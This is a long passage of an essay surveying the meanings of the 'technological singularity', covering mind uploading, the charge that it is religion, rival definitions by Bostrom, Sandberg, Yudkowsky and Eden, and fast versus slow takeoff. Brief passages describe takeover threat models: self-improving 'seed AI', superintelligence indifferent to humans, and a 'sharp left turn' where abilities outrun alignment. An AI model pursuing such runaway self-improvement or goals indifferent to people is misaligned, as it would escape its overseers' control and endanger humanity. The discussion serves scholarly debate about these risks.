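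In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec had already described how a living person might be uploaded. Uploading means scanning a brain in enough detail to build a working model of it, then running the model on a computer. In Moravec's version, a robot surgeon opens the skull of a conscious patient. It measures a thin layer of brain tissue and writes a program that imitates the cells in it. The patient can press a button to switch from the tissue to the simulation and check that nothing feels different. Once the patient is satisfied, the surgeon removes the layer and starts on the next. At the end, the skull is empty, and the surgeon connects the mind, now running on the computer, to a new body.

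Moravec thought that such a mind could travel as a signal, visit a robot body near a distant star and beam itself home with new memories. He justified the idea with a theory he called "pattern-identity", which holds that a person is the pattern and process in the head and body, not the material that supports them, which he dismissed as "mere jelly". *Mind Children*, the book that made this promise of survival, also estimated when computers would match the brain, and Vinge cited that estimate in 1993.

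The Extropians made human transcendence a goal, although they defined the singularity only as the moment when technical progress would be fastest. Max More, who led the movement, wrote in 1998 that he looked forward to becoming a superintelligence himself, but he doubted the singularity. He expected a "Surge" instead of a sudden break, because even a superintelligence would need money and other people's cooperation to change the world.

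Vinge was more uneasy about the prospect. In *Technological singularity*, he wrote that he would be more comfortable if "these transcendental events" were a thousand years away instead of twenty. He had hoped that intelligence amplification would be a safer route, since it "allows our participation in a kind of transcendence", but he could not say that it was. He also thought that immortality would be of little use unless the mind grew into something else, because a mind of fixed capacity would start to repeat itself after a few thousand years, like a loop of tape.

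Vinge closed the paper with the physicist Freeman Dyson's remark that God is "what mind becomes when it has passed beyond the scale of our comprehension". Dyson defined God by a limit on human understanding, which does not imply that such a mind would be good or do anything for us. Vinge wrote that the new era fitted many of our happiest dreams but also looked a lot like his worst case, and he thought it too different to judge by ordinary ideas of good and evil.

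Kurzweil had fewer doubts. As Proudfoot reports, he called death a tragedy and rejected the view that it gives life meaning. He expected people with tiny robots in their brains to be more non-biological than biological by the 2030s. Later, their minds would run as software, with virtual or physical bodies when they wanted them. Eventually intelligence would fill the matter and energy of the universe, and the universe would "wake up" and become conscious. Kurzweil said this was about as close to God as he could imagine. In Teilhard's account, God draws evolution towards its end, whereas Kurzweil had humans and their machines producing something like God.

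### What superintelligence leaves out

Superintelligence and transcendence could each occur without the other. Engineers might build a machine that surpasses every human mind while people go on living and dying in ordinary bodies. Or surgeons might upload a person of average intelligence, whose mind would then run in a machine at its old speed. If the upload is still that person, a human being has left biology behind without anyone becoming more intelligent.

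Human transcendence follows from superintelligence only if one also assumes that minds can run on other hardware, that a copy of a person is the same person, that humans would share in the gains, and that the outcome would be good.

Computing bears most directly on whether minds can run on hardware other than brains. Participants in the 1992 workshop that Vinge described generally agreed that they can, but the philosopher John Searle and the mathematician Roger Penrose disagreed. Penrose argued that human thought includes steps that no computer can carry out, so a machine that could do everything people can do would be strong evidence against his view. Searle argued that running a program is never enough for understanding. He allowed that a machine might behave exactly like a person and understand nothing, so no machine's performance could refute his view.

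Engineers could test part of the premise by modelling a simple animal's brain and comparing the model's behaviour with the animal's. They would have to find out which details matter. If a human brain has 100 trillion connections and one number describes each well enough, the model needs 100 trillion numbers. If the chemistry of each connection takes a thousand numbers, the model is a thousand times larger. Better hardware might eventually hold either model, but engineers would still need to work out which one is right and how to scan a living brain.

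Even a model that behaved perfectly might have no experiences. Moravec and Tipler replied that a simulated world is real to the people inside it. Proudfoot objected that they had assumed what they needed to show, because the simulation can be real to someone only if a simulated mind is actually a mind.

Copying raises a philosophical problem for pattern-identity. If having Anna's pattern is enough to be Anna, then two computers that run the same scan of her brain both contain Anna. But if both are Anna, they are the same person, which is hard to believe a week later, when one has learned French in Paris and the other, in Lagos, knows nothing about it. One could reply that a copy is Anna only if it is the only one, but then her survival depends on whether someone makes a second copy. Proudfoot argues that if a backup is a mere copy, it remains a mere copy even when nobody makes another.

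The philosopher Derek Parfit offered a way around the problem by suggesting that identity may not be what matters. He thought that if someone in the future has the original person's memories, character and intentions, dying this way is "about as good as ordinary survival". This avoids the contradiction but concedes that the original person dies, so Kurzweil's readers might not regard it as an escape from death.

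Francis Heylighen, a systems theorist replying to Proudfoot in the same volume, thought that in her logical puzzles she expected too much precision from a vague everyday idea. Almost every atom in his body and much of his personality had changed since childhood, and he held that only continuity made him the same person. He therefore accepted that gradually replacing the body with electronics could preserve someone, but not that a machine could recreate a person decades after death. Moravec's layer-by-layer surgery comes close to providing this continuity, while Tipler's resurrection does not. But continuity does not solve the problem of duplicates, because once a mind is a program, someone can copy it, and each copy continues the original without a gap.

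Kurzweil faced this question when he discussed recreating his own father. According to *Machines of Loving Grace*, he granted that one could argue philosophically that the recreation would not be his father, but said it would be more like his father than his father would be if he were still alive. His father would have kept changing had he lived, so a recreation might well be closer to the man Kurzweil remembers, but it would not follow that the dead man was alive again. Old friends could test the resemblance by trying to tell the recreation from the man they knew. This would not test identity, because two recreations would both pass and both sincerely claim to be him.

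Who would benefit is partly a technical question and partly a political one. In the 1998 exchange that Hanson collected, Anders Sandberg used mobile phones as an example. In the 1980s, when almost only the rich had them, Swedes called them the "yuppie's teddy bear", but by the time he wrote, a sizeable share of Swedes owned one. He warned, however, that differences between groups would grow if new technology appeared faster than it spread. For example, if a brain enhancement takes ten years to reach everyone and a new one appears every twenty years, latecomers catch up each time. If a new one appears every year, they stay about ten enhancements behind, and the gap in ability widens if each enhancement brings a bigger gain than the last.

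Phone companies also had a reason to reach more people, because they wanted customers, but a superintelligence might need nothing from us. Tipler thought that the Omega Point would give us immortality because it loves us. Proudfoot calls this unjustified anthropomorphism. Moravec imagined the dead living on as "valued houseguests" in vast artificial minds, but he too had to assume that those minds would want them there.

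The claim that the outcome would be good is a moral one. Yudkowsky, still in his teens, made the boldest case for it in the 1998 exchange. He did not know whether superintelligent beings would improve humans or take them apart for their atoms, but he said his first allegiance was to the singularity, by which he meant runaway self-improvement. He reasoned that such beings would be better than humans at working out what is good, and more likely to act on it. He acknowledged that this assumes there are moral truths to discover, and he later abandoned the position.

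Bostrom's contribution to the same exchange offers a good answer. He saw nothing implausible about a superintelligence whose only purpose was to turn the universe's matter into as many park benches as possible, though he found it hard to imagine why anyone would build one. If he is right, a mind could know every moral truth and still have no goal except making park benches. Experiments could show whether more capable systems tend to treat people better, but they could not show that a future without biological humans would be worth having.

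### Warnings from sympathisers

The 1998 exchange appeared in *Extropy*, the Extropians' magazine. Several contributors were sympathetic to the idea but worried about its resemblance to religion. The science-fiction writer David Brin placed Vinge's singularity in a long tradition of hopes for a higher state of being. For most of history, people had sought that state through prayer, moral behaviour or mental discipline. In the twentieth century some began to seek it through knowledge and skill, which Brin called "techno-transcendentalism". His examples included Marxism, Freudianism and eugenics, along with the enthusiasm for nuclear power in the 1950s and for space colonies in the 1970s and 1980s. He noted that such hopes often come with contempt for contemporary society and a belief in salvation outside it.

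Brin nevertheless thought a singularity highly likely, because he found the alternative "simply too awful to accept". He argued that weapons of mass destruction were spreading so fast that humanity would perish unless it quickly grew wiser. This is a reason to want a singularity, not evidence that one will come, and it comes close to the wishful thinking he had just described. Vinge replied that he suspected a wish for reasoned conclusions that would also satisfy "some kind of inner needs" had drawn him to the subject.

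Another contributor to the exchange, the writer Damien Broderick, quoted Sandberg's warning. Sandberg distinguished the "Transcension", in which people become something completely different and unknowable, from the singularity as a slowing of progress or a limit on prediction. He considered the Transcension the most dangerous version because it is the most overwhelming. He said that discussions of it often stopped when someone claimed that nobody can predict anything about the world afterwards, much as a religious believer might say "It is the Will of God". It also made many people feel helpless because they saw it as inevitable. The warning matters in practice because someone who thinks that uploaded minds will be beyond all human concerns is unlikely to ask who will own the computers they run on.

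Peter McCluskey, another contributor, suggested replacing "singularity" with "the transcendence" or "the transcension". He thought the mathematical associations of "singularity" encouraged people with apocalyptic tendencies to expect an instantaneous jump, when an S-shaped curve was more realistic. Vinge liked "the transcendence" because it did not suggest that anything would become infinite, but he thought its greatest weakness might be its association with religious transformations.

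Vinge was right to worry about that. The name "the transcendence" would have removed a misleading suggestion about mathematics but added an unproved claim about human destiny. People who expected superintelligent machines, but not a higher form of human life, would have had to use that name too.

### The charge that it is religion

Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, made Brin's comparison much more exact. In *Apocalyptic AI*, Geraci (2008) identified three main elements of early Jewish and Christian apocalypticism: alienation from the world, desire for a heavenly new one, and the transformation of human beings so that they can live there in purified bodies. He found the same elements in popular books on robotics and AI, where they carried the authority of science. Geraci and Robinson later explained that Moravec's alienation comes from the failings of biological minds, such as slow learning.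 Moravec also sets machine against biology and software against hardware, much as older writers set the mind or soul against the body.

Geraci argued that this vision grew out of Western religious culture, and noted that other approaches to robots and AI are common in Japan. That difference supports his account, because one would expect the vision to be just as common in Japan if the technology alone suggested it. Thelot (2026), in *The AI Apocalypse*, also finds the same dream of escaping the body among Moravec's and Kurzweil's successors. But Geraci's argument is about where the idea came from and how it is organised, so he could be right even if uploading turned out to work.

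Proudfoot goes further, calling the doctrine "techno-supernaturalism", a fusion of science and religion. She too points out parallels with religious writing. Kurzweil wrote that the singularity, like the sun, is hard to look at directly, and Saint Anselm wrote similarly of the light in which God dwells. The medieval rabbi Moses Maimonides expected souls without bodies to enjoy endless bliss, and in an imaginary letter by Bostrom, a posthuman describes joys that we "cannot fathom".

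However, she mainly argues that uploading faces the same philosophical problems as spiritual resurrection, above all how the being who exists afterwards can be the person who lived before. She argues that forecasts about chips and brain scanners cannot solve this problem, because anyone who promises survival also needs a theory of what it is for a person to survive. She concludes that the belief seems to rest as much on faith as on science. This charge is more serious than Geraci's because it concerns the reasons for the belief, and the difficulty over duplicates supports it.

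In the same volume, Selmer Bringsjord, Alexander Bringsjord and Paul Bello accused believers in the singularity of fideism, which means believing on faith without adequate argument or evidence. They compared the singularity to the miracles of traditional Christianity, since both are very important events, remote in time, that nobody now can observe. They found neither a rigorous argument nor good empirical evidence to justify believing in it. They held that an argument is only as strong as its weakest step, and they attacked Chalmers's premise that human-level AI will eventually exist. If the human mind processes information in ways that no ordinary computer can, then AI that runs on ordinary computers will never match it.

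They showed only that Chalmers's premise is uncertain because the mind might work like this. They did not claim that the singularity would never happen. Despite the comparison with miracles, their target was the intelligence explosion. They set aside the idea of life outside a biological body, so their argument counts against Good as much as against Kurzweil.

Vinge replied that pure deduction is of little use outside mathematics, and that people who plan for future technology have to consider several scenarios and watch for signs of each. Michael Anissimov, a writer on futurism, added that decades of evidence from cognitive science suggests that a computer could, in principle, do everything the brain does. Vinge is right that certainty is too high a standard, since hardly any engineering forecast would meet it. Bringsjord and his colleagues have a stronger case when they ask for evidence,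 but someone who weighs the evidence and gives an intelligence explosion a 30% chance is not relying on faith.

### What the resemblance proves

Some defenders thought critics who called the singularity a religion were attacking the wrong idea. Yudkowsky (2007) distinguished three serious schools of thought about the singularity, then complained about a "dreaded fourth meaning", which he called apocalyptism. In this version, which has neither premises nor a conclusion, some crazy nerds believe that something huge and unspecified is going to happen, and outsiders dismiss it as "geek religion". He objected that people invent this meaning after reading second-hand reports and miss all three of the interesting theses.

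This is a fair complaint about critics who have never read Good or Vinge, but some of the religious meaning came from the singularity's own proponents. Yudkowsky himself had called its final stage "the Techno-Rapture or Final Dawn" in 1998, and Kurzweil's promises about death and God are specific enough to criticise.

Cannon took a more relaxed view in *Technological Singularity as Religious Ideology* (2011), holding that the singularity is compatible with religious views but is not itself a religion. This is plainly true of Good's argument, which a Christian and an atheist could accept for the same reasons. Transcendence is harder to keep religiously neutral because it offers its own answer to what happens after death.

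A resemblance to religion does not show that a claim is false. Alchemists hoped to turn base metals into gold, partly for spiritual reasons, and in 1980 physicists did turn a few thousand atoms of bismuth into gold. The alchemists' motives had no bearing on whether it was possible. Uploading could likewise be possible even if everyone who proposed it was afraid of dying.

The resemblance to religion is a reason to discount believers' confidence, but it does not refute their arguments. If people in every age have hoped to escape death whatever the evidence, the fact that many intelligent people expect to do so now is weak evidence that they will. Vinge made a similar point in 1998 about Yudkowsky's claim that the singularity was both good and nearly inevitable. He noted that this combination had driven many of the most successful ideologies, whether or not they were true, but added that sometimes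 it is true.

Human transcendence is irrelevant to most fears about AI. Eden (2016), in *The Singularity Controversy*, complained that people who mock the singularity as the "rapture of the nerds" make the whole debate look illegitimate, including the part about safety. He argued that careful writers worry about machines that are indifferent to us rather than hostile. Such machines could do great harm even if nobody ever uploads a mind.

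### How far transcendence departs from computing

Uploading a mind would partly break from the methods of computing. The uploaded mind would run on a computer as a simulation, which is an established technique. But people would copy the program from a living brain instead of writing it or training it on examples, and they would need scanners that computer science alone cannot provide.

Human transcendence does not require a sudden change in the pace of technological progress. If surgeons first uploaded a person's mind in 2300, after centuries of slow progress, they would have done what Moravec described. Kurzweil needs accelerating growth only to support the date he predicts.

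People who promise transcendence also cannot consistently claim that the future after the singularity is completely unforeseeable, because they predict endless life and great happiness, which are broad features of that future.

This claim is entirely about a break in kind, but whether that break would be human transcendence depends on whether an uploaded copy is the same person as the original. If it is, humans would pass into a new form of existence by uploading themselves. Otherwise they would die and machines with their memories would replace them, which would also be a break in kind.

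## Attempts to sort the meanings, and the dispute over who may define the word

By 1998, someone who accepted Good's intelligence explosion but doubted that anyone would ever upload a mind could not easily say whether they believed in the singularity. Nick Bostrom, Anders Sandberg, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Amnon Eden each tried to separate the claims people were making with the word. Their lists differed, which raised the question of who, if anyone, gets to decide what the word means.

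### Bostrom's three claims

In his 1998 comment on Vinge, Bostrom found three ideas behind the word, which he called Verticality (technical progress becomes extremely fast), Superintelligence (someone creates it) and Unpredictability (we can know almost nothing about what follows). Vinge seemed to believe all three, but Bostrom could not tell which of them belonged to the definition. If progress became extremely fast and superintelligence arrived, but people could still roughly foresee what would happen next, one could say either that there had been no singularity or that there had been one and Vinge was wrong about its nature. Bostrom thought the choice was purely verbal, but wanted it made so that people would stop talking past one another.

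In his replies, Vinge called Verticality "just a plausible side effect" of superintelligence, so superhuman minds that changed the world slowly would still count as a singularity. He also agreed with Bostrom that nanotechnology, the building of machines molecule by molecule, would not bring about a singularity without superintelligence. Bostrom's own case is harder to settle from these replies. Vinge's milder claim was only that progress would become harder to understand than before, so a future that people could foresee in outline but not follow in detail would still fit his description. If people could follow it as easily as earlier progress, half of that description would be false, and Vinge did not say whether he would still call it a singularity.

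Bostrom already had a reason to keep unpredictability out of the definition. In an email discussion a year earlier, Dan Clemmensen had defined the singularity as the point past which prediction becomes meaningless. Bostrom (1997), in *Re: Black Goo*, answered that this made the singularity depend on who was predicting and when. If he could make a meaningful prediction about the future of intelligence, the singularity would not occur for him, even if change accelerated immensely and computing power exploded.

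### Sandberg's three meanings, then nine

Sandberg's list in the 1998 exchange also had three entries: the Transcension, the inflection point (when progress begins to slow) and the prediction horizon. Only the prediction horizon is clearly on Bostrom's list too. Bostrom left out the inflection point but included intelligent machines, which had no separate entry on Sandberg's list.

By 2010 Sandberg had collected nine meanings from the literature:

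- accelerating change, in which technology grows exponentially or faster
- self-improving technology, in which better tools speed up the development of still better ones
- an intelligence explosion
- the emergence of superintelligence, by whatever route
- a prediction horizon
- a phase transition to a new form of organisation, such as posthumans succeeding humanity
- a complexity disaster, in which a more and more interconnected world becomes more productive but less stable, until a crisis changes how it works
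- an inflection point
- infinite progress in a finite time, which he thought few people, if any, found plausible

He added that any of these might involve one small group or the whole economy, and might unfold on the timescale of computers, hardware development, human lives or history. That makes 72 combinations, though some make little sense. People also disagree about whether the important thing is a moment, a process or a long trend.

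Such a long list is useful because it separates things that usually appear together. In a model that Sandberg took from a sketch by Yudkowsky, human intelligence stays constant and machine intelligence rises by the same amount every year. Suppose all human adults score between 98 and 100 on some scale, and machines start at 0 and gain two points a year. For 49 years the machines are below everyone, and observers see little of interest. In the next year they pass through the whole human range. Superintelligence then takes people by surprise, even though progress never accelerated.

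The nine entries describe different kinds of things, so a single event could fit four or five of them at once. Self-improving technology and the intelligence explosion are causes, the prediction horizon is an effect on observers, and the inflection point is a feature of a curve. Sandberg observed that Vinge's 1993 essay used several of the meanings. This need not be a mistake, but it becomes one when a writer gives evidence for one meaning and draws a conclusion about another.

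### Claims that agree until someone strengthens them

Three years before Sandberg's survey, Yudkowsky grouped views of the singularity into three schools and split each into a modest "core claim" and a "strong claim".

The core claim of the Accelerating Change school is that technology feeds on itself, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change to expect. Its strong claim is that change follows smooth curves, which let us predict fairly precisely when new technologies will arrive. The core claim of the Event Horizon school is that technology will soon improve on human intelligence and make the future stranger than most science fiction. Its strong claim is that this future is absolutely unpredictable. The core claim of the Intelligence Explosion school is that smarter minds can make themselves smarter still. Its strong claim is that this loop rapidly produces superintelligence before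 it meets physical limits.

The core claims support one another. If technology accelerates, it should improve on human intelligence sooner. The improved minds can then speed up technology further, and a world they shape is likely to be strange. Yudkowsky's main point, however, was that the strong claims tend to conflict. His example was a forecaster who extends the present version of Moore's law to 2099, past the arrival of AI more intelligent than people.

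Suppose this AI arrives in 2045. The forecaster assumes one doubling every two years and so expects 27 more doublings by 2099, which would multiply the number of transistors on a chip by about 134 million. According to the strong Event Horizon claim, nobody in our position can know this, because minds beyond our understanding will decide what happens to chips. According to the strong Intelligence Explosion claim, growth will be much faster than the forecaster expects. If the new designers doubled the number every two months, they would finish all 27 doublings by the middle of 2049.

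The other two schools conflict, although Yudkowsky did not spell this out. Expecting intelligence to surge until it meets physical limits is a prediction about the period after superhuman minds appear. If that period is absolutely unpredictable, no one can justify that prediction.

All of these conflicts concern what happens after smarter minds arrive. Vinge did not contradict himself, because he used the hardware trend to estimate when they would arrive and claimed a horizon only from then on. Kurzweil is more open to the charge of contradiction because his curves continue to 2100. He could reply that machine designers keep the curve going as each improvement becomes harder, so the explosion is already part of the trend. That would be consistent, but he would need to explain why the extra designers produce just enough progress to stay on the curve.

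Yudkowsky complained about people who mix the schools together into "Singularity paste". He also refused to count a definition as a school of thought unless it had premises and a conclusion. The Extropians' inflection point failed this test because nothing followed from calling the moment of fastest progress a singularity. The test is good for deciding which ideas deserve discussion, but it can't settle what a word means. Many words have definitions with no argument attached, and the Extropians did use "singularity" in the sense they gave it.

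### Eden's formula

The others divided the meanings, but Eden looked for common features. He wrote that "all careful expositions" of a singularity by the middle of the century include acceleration, discontinuity and superintelligence. A few years earlier, he and his co-editors had left superintelligence out of their definition because they took it to be implied.

The formula does not describe well how people use the word. Eden traced the modern term to von Neumann and called his remark canonical, but the remark does not mention superintelligence. The Extropians' singularity is the point where acceleration ends. The one Altman described in 2025 arrives along one smooth curve. Eden could answer that some of these are not careful expositions, but if "careful" just means including all three features, the claim is true by definition.

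Kurzweil is the hardest case, because Eden clearly counted him as a serious author, yet Kurzweil denied that his curve contains any discontinuity. Eden could include him only by using "discontinuity" loosely, to mean a turning point in history that might last a few hours or be spread over decades, a description that also fits the industrial revolution. Elsewhere Eden described the discontinuity more strictly, as an event horizon past which we can neither understand nor foresee events. That doesn't fit Kurzweil, who thought it difficult but possible to see past the singularity. Eden was stricter with the physicist Eric Chaisson, whom he placed among the critics because Chaisson accepted acceleration and superintelligence but not discontinuity.

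"Acceleration" is just as loosely defined. Eden let it refer to intelligence, computing per dollar, economic growth or the flow of energy through a system, so two authors could satisfy the formula while measuring unrelated quantities. In the model where machines improve by the same amount each year, nothing accelerates, though superintelligence still arrives and people may well call it a turning point.

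The formula works better as a recommendation. Anyone who adopted it would have to say what is accelerating, what breaks, and whose intelligence becomes superhuman.

### Artificial minds or enhanced humans

The last of those questions led Eden to his more useful finding, that people use "singularity" for two opposite futures. In one, artificial superintelligence appears and, without precautions, becomes one of the greatest threats to human existence. In the other, people merge with technology, become superintelligent themselves, and overcome disease, ageing and hunger. A reader who learns about one future from a newspaper and the other from Kurzweil may think the two sources disagree about how likely an event is, when they are describing different events. Eden found that even articles meant to correct myths about AI confused the two.

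He presented the outcome as a race between machines and enhanced humans, and quoted a question by the philosopher David Pearce: "Will our successors be our descendants?" It is a good question because the two routes require different technologies and create different dangers. Making AI safer, for example, does little about the danger that only the rich could buy brain implants.

But Eden combined the distinction between artificial and human minds with the one between terrible and wonderful outcomes, and the two need not match. Good hoped for a docile machine that would serve people, while Vinge could not promise that intelligence amplification would be safe. Eden wrote later in the same report that a superintelligence might be lethally indifferent to ordinary people whether it was artificial or posthuman. Many routes also mix human and artificial minds, as in Vinge's network that "wakes up"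 together with its users.

### Vinge's concept or Earth's event

These attempts all sorted what people had said. Yudkowsky had doubted that this was worth doing when he argued with Robin Hanson in the 1998 email debate.

Hanson had organised the debate because he found conversations about the singularity too wide-ranging to examine any one topic critically. He invited 34 people to comment specifically on Vinge's concept, but several participants preferred their own versions. Hanson had not responded to a scenario of Bostrom's because he believed Vinge had disavowed it, and he wrote that he supposed he should stop responding to Yudkowsky too.

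On 11 September, in the thread *Singularity: Human AI to superhuman*, Yudkowsky (1998) objected that Vinge's idea was correct but too abstract to check. He argued that people could debate it only after someone had supplied a specific model with assumptions others could challenge. He considered the models in certain novels specific enough, along with his own model of a "seed AI", a program that starts out less capable than a person and improves itself.

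An hour later, Hanson (1998) replied that Yudkowsky's assumptions were too unusual to represent what Vinge probably meant. Hanson had asked about Vinge's concept "to avoid this elephant that becomes all things to all people". If Vinge could not defend it, Hanson would be content with a consensus that Vinge had not supported his vision with a coherent analysis.

Yudkowsky then wrote that he thought they disagreed because Hanson treated the singularity as a concept in Vinge's mind, while he himself saw it as "a real event that happens to a civilization", which Vinge had noticed rather than invented. "I'm asking about *Earth's* Singularity," he added. Facts about the Earth were open to discussion, he argued, but facts about Vinge were available only if Vinge took the time to supply them. If improvements to human brains brought about the event, Yudkowsky's description of a seed AI would turn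 out to be irrelevant, but the singularity would still have happened.

Vinge joined in five days later and undermined Hanson's plan. He said he had not ruled out Bostrom's scenario, in which people upload their minds. He also said that the form of the posthuman world was "not at all specified or restricted", and that the transition might be sudden or gradual, or might never happen. Hanson, who had assumed that Vinge's concept was specific enough to keep a discussion focused, conceded with "O.K. Uncle". He concluded that Vinge's dramatic opinions about timing and speed, which Hanson most wanted to test, were not part of the concept.

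### A description or a pointer

Hanson and Yudkowsky had different ideas of how a word gets its meaning. In Hanson's approach, a description fixes what "singularity" means, and if nothing ever fits the description, there is no singularity. In Yudkowsky's, the word refers to something real, and people can talk about it even if they are wrong about its nature. People talked about water, for example, for thousands of years before anyone knew it was made of hydrogen and oxygen.

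But nobody can point at a future event the way people could point at water, so a better comparison is with planets that astronomers named before they had seen them. In 1846 the French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier calculated where an unknown planet must be if its gravity was disturbing the orbit of Uranus. Observers looked there and found Neptune. Le Verrier had put it about a fifth too far from the sun, but nobody concluded that he had meant a different planet. In 1859 he used the same reasoning to explain an oddity in Mercury's orbit, and the proposed planet came to be called Vulcan. Vulcan does not exist, and Einstein's theory of gravity later explained the oddity without it.

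Neptune's name survived Le Verrier's mistake because he had identified the planet by the disturbance it caused in an orbit, and something was causing that disturbance. Yudkowsky's approach can work for the singularity if he also says which part of the description identifies the event and which parts may turn out to be wrong. He came close when he listed superhuman intelligence, unknowability and a change in the basic rules as features his version shared with Vinge's concept, and added positive feedback. But he did not say which of the four the event could lack, which leaves Bostrom's question unanswered. He also had less evidence than Le Verrier, who could measure the disturbance before anyone had found its cause. In 1998, no one had measured an effect that only a coming singularity could explain.

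Yudkowsky was right that nobody can find out what will happen to the Earth by studying Vinge's intentions, and Hanson was right that a claim must stay fixed while people examine it. The specific model Yudkowsky demanded would also keep the claim fixed, but it would make the word "singularity" unnecessary, because people could argue directly about the model's assumptions about what a seed AI can do and how fast it improves.

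By 2007, Yudkowsky was also trying to restrict how people used the word. He wrote that the Event Horizon was its original meaning because Vinge had coined the term. Vinge had never claimed the authority to define it. In 1998 he had agreed with Sandberg that people could reasonably use the term in several ways, named von Neumann as the first person he knew of to have used it, and described his own use as limited to one form of progress. Yudkowsky's four features of 1998 had also combined the Event Horizon with the Intelligence Explosion, much like the mixing of meanings he later complained about.

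### The meanings and the four breaks

None of the four authors sorted the meanings by what they imply about established computing. The table sorts the main ones this way. Each entry records what people who use the word in that sense claim, whether or not they have good reasons.

| Meaning | Method | Pace | Foreseeability | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Von Neumann's turning point | not stated | only at the end | not clearly claimed | yes |
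| Intelligence explosion (Good) | new designer, technique left open | yes | details only | only if the machine is not docile |
| Superhuman intelligence (Vinge) | mostly no | yes, as a likely side effect | total at first, partial by 1998 | yes |
| Accelerating change (Kurzweil) | no, new methods belong to the trend | no | partial | yes, but not because of the curve |
| Finite-time singularity (von Foerster) | not addressed | only at the final date | the equation stops there | not addressed |
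| Inflection point (Extropians, Modis) | no | yes, a slowdown | no | no |
| Transcendence (Moravec) | partly, because of brain scanning | not needed | no | yes |

The claim that the singularity breaks with everything before it could refer to any row of the table, as could the reply that it merely continues computing. Kurzweil and Good disagree about pace, which is the conflict behind Yudkowsky's example of 2099. The Extropians and Good both expect a break in pace, but in opposite directions.

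Two of Bostrom's three claims have their own columns, since Verticality concerns pace and Unpredictability concerns foreseeability. Superintelligence has no column because it could cause all four breaks but guarantees none of them. Agreement that superintelligence is coming has never ended the dispute because two people can expect the same machine in the same year and still disagree about every column.

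### Dropping the word

Sandberg reported in 2010 that some critics had concluded people should stop using the word. One of the better reasons, found in his survey, is that many people had assumed a technological singularity must involve a mathematical one and had dismissed the whole subject as physically impossible, although hardly anyone in the field expected infinite progress. Eden wrote that films had also tied the word to armies of hostile robots, so critics attacked the plot of *Terminator* and thought they had answered Good or Vinge.

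Researchers who worry about advanced AI have largely stopped using the word. Bostrom wrote at the start of *Superintelligence* (2014) that the book was not about the "miscellaneous notions sometimes gathered under the rubric of 'the singularity'". The Singularity Institute, which had defined the singularity as the creation of smarter-than-human intelligence, renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. According to AISafety.info, a website that explains AI safety to newcomers, people have used the term inconsistently, and it is no longer common among those working on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend. The decline is confined to that community, and Altman and Musk have both announced a singularity to a far larger audience.

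AISafety.info lists several terms that have replaced "singularity" for parts of its meaning. "Intelligence explosion" refers to a mechanism, Good's feedback loop, while "hard takeoff" and "soft takeoff" describe how suddenly superintelligence arrives. The newer terms are an improvement because the mechanism and the speed are separate questions, and some views about them are hard to state using only the word "singularity". The AI researcher Paul Christiano, for example, thinks an intelligence explosion very likely but expects a slow takeoff. Yudkowsky now thinks that ordinary improvements by human engineers might produce leaps in ability large enough for a hard takeoff before AI begins to improve itself, and so without Good's loop.

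The new terms have problems of their own. Christiano's "slow" takeoff ends in hyperbolic growth, which approaches infinity at a definite date, so it is slow only compared with an overnight jump. Some writers contrast fast with slow and others continuous with discontinuous, but a continuous process can also become very fast. The meaning of "FOOM" has already changed. AISafety.info treats it as roughly a synonym for a hard takeoff, whereas in 2007 Yudkowsky used it for the feedback loop running out of control. Nate Soares's newer phrase, "sharp left turn", again combines two claims: that an AI system's abilities will suddenly extend to many new fields, and that its alignment will not extend with them.

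All of these terms also depend on the word "intelligence", which Eden thought was no clearer than "singularity". He pointed out that textbooks tend to define AI by whatever tasks seem difficult but solvable at the time. In the 1970s those included playing chess well, but by 2016 a phone could play at grandmaster level. IQ tests do not solve the problem, because they do not measure creative genius or social skill, and it is unclear how to apply them to a machine. People can therefore agree on the definition of a takeoff and still disagree about whether one has begun.

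Even so, the newer vocabulary is clearer than the word it replaced, mainly because each term covers less. The new terms describe how superintelligence might arrive, but none covers Vinge's horizon or Kurzweil's merger of people and machines. Anyone who wants to discuss those ideas still has to use the old word or explain them from the beginning.

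## Sudden or gradual: whether superintelligence needs a break in the trend

Vinge wrote in 1993 that when superhuman intelligence arrived, it might seem as if all our machines had suddenly woken up. He wondered what would happen a month or two later, or even a day or two. People who doubt that timetable now usually argue about takeoff, the passage from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence. Many on both sides expect superintelligence to transform the world, but they disagree about whether it will be a jump or a continuation of an existing trend.

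### Fast, discontinuous and local

A takeoff is fast if it takes little calendar time. It is discontinuous if progress jumps so far off its earlier trend that a forecast based on that trend would be badly wrong. It is local if one project pulls far ahead of everyone else instead of advancing along with the rest of the economy. People often confuse these properties. The term "hard takeoff", as AISafety.info uses it, covers both speed and suddenness, but growth can be very fast without any jump.

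Two hypothetical economies each start with an output of 100. In the smooth one, output grows by 5% in the first year, and the growth rate then rises by half every year, to 7.5%, 11.25% and so on. In the other, output grows by 2% every year except the fifth, when an invention raises output by 50%.

| End of year | Smooth economy | Economy with a jump |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 113 | 104 |
| 4 | 147 | 108 |
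| 5 | 184 | 162 |
| 6 | 254 | 166 |
| 8 | 738 | 172 |
| 10 | 4,923 | 179 |

The economy that grows smoothly is 49 times larger after a decade, and anyone who knew its growth rule could have predicted every figure. The economy that departs sharply from its trend is only 79% larger after the same period.

The speed of progress also affects how much a head start matters. Suppose two companies improve at the same rate on some measure of ability, and one is six months ahead. If the measure doubles every two years, the leader scores 19% higher. If it doubles every month, the leader scores 64 times higher, although neither company has left its trend. An ordinary head start can therefore make a fast takeoff local, with one company far ahead of the other, unless the follower can copy the leader's work.

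### A sudden machine in a slow world

Max More doubted in 1998 that everything would change within weeks of the first superintelligence. Even if the machine appeared abruptly, he thought the world would change continuously, because the machine would have to work at the pace of the slower organisations around it. Physical changes would also take time unless robots and molecular manufacturing already existed. He did not expect one superintelligence, or even a few, to speed up the economy much.

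His evidence was that companies had used computers for decades, but their productivity improved visibly only after they reorganised their work around the machines. This is good evidence about tools that people have to learn to use, but weaker evidence about a machine that could run a company of its own, since nobody would have to reorganise an existing company first.

### Hanson's growth eras

Robin Hanson thought abrupt change had happened before. In *Economics Of The Singularity* (IEEE Spectrum, 2008), he divided history into eras of steady exponential growth. The hunter-gatherer population doubled about every 250,000 years. The farming population doubled about every 900 years, some 250 times as fast. Under industry, world output has doubled about every 15 years, 60 times the farming rate. Hanson called each change of era a singularity, meaning "an overwhelming departure from prior trends"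 followed by very rapid change.

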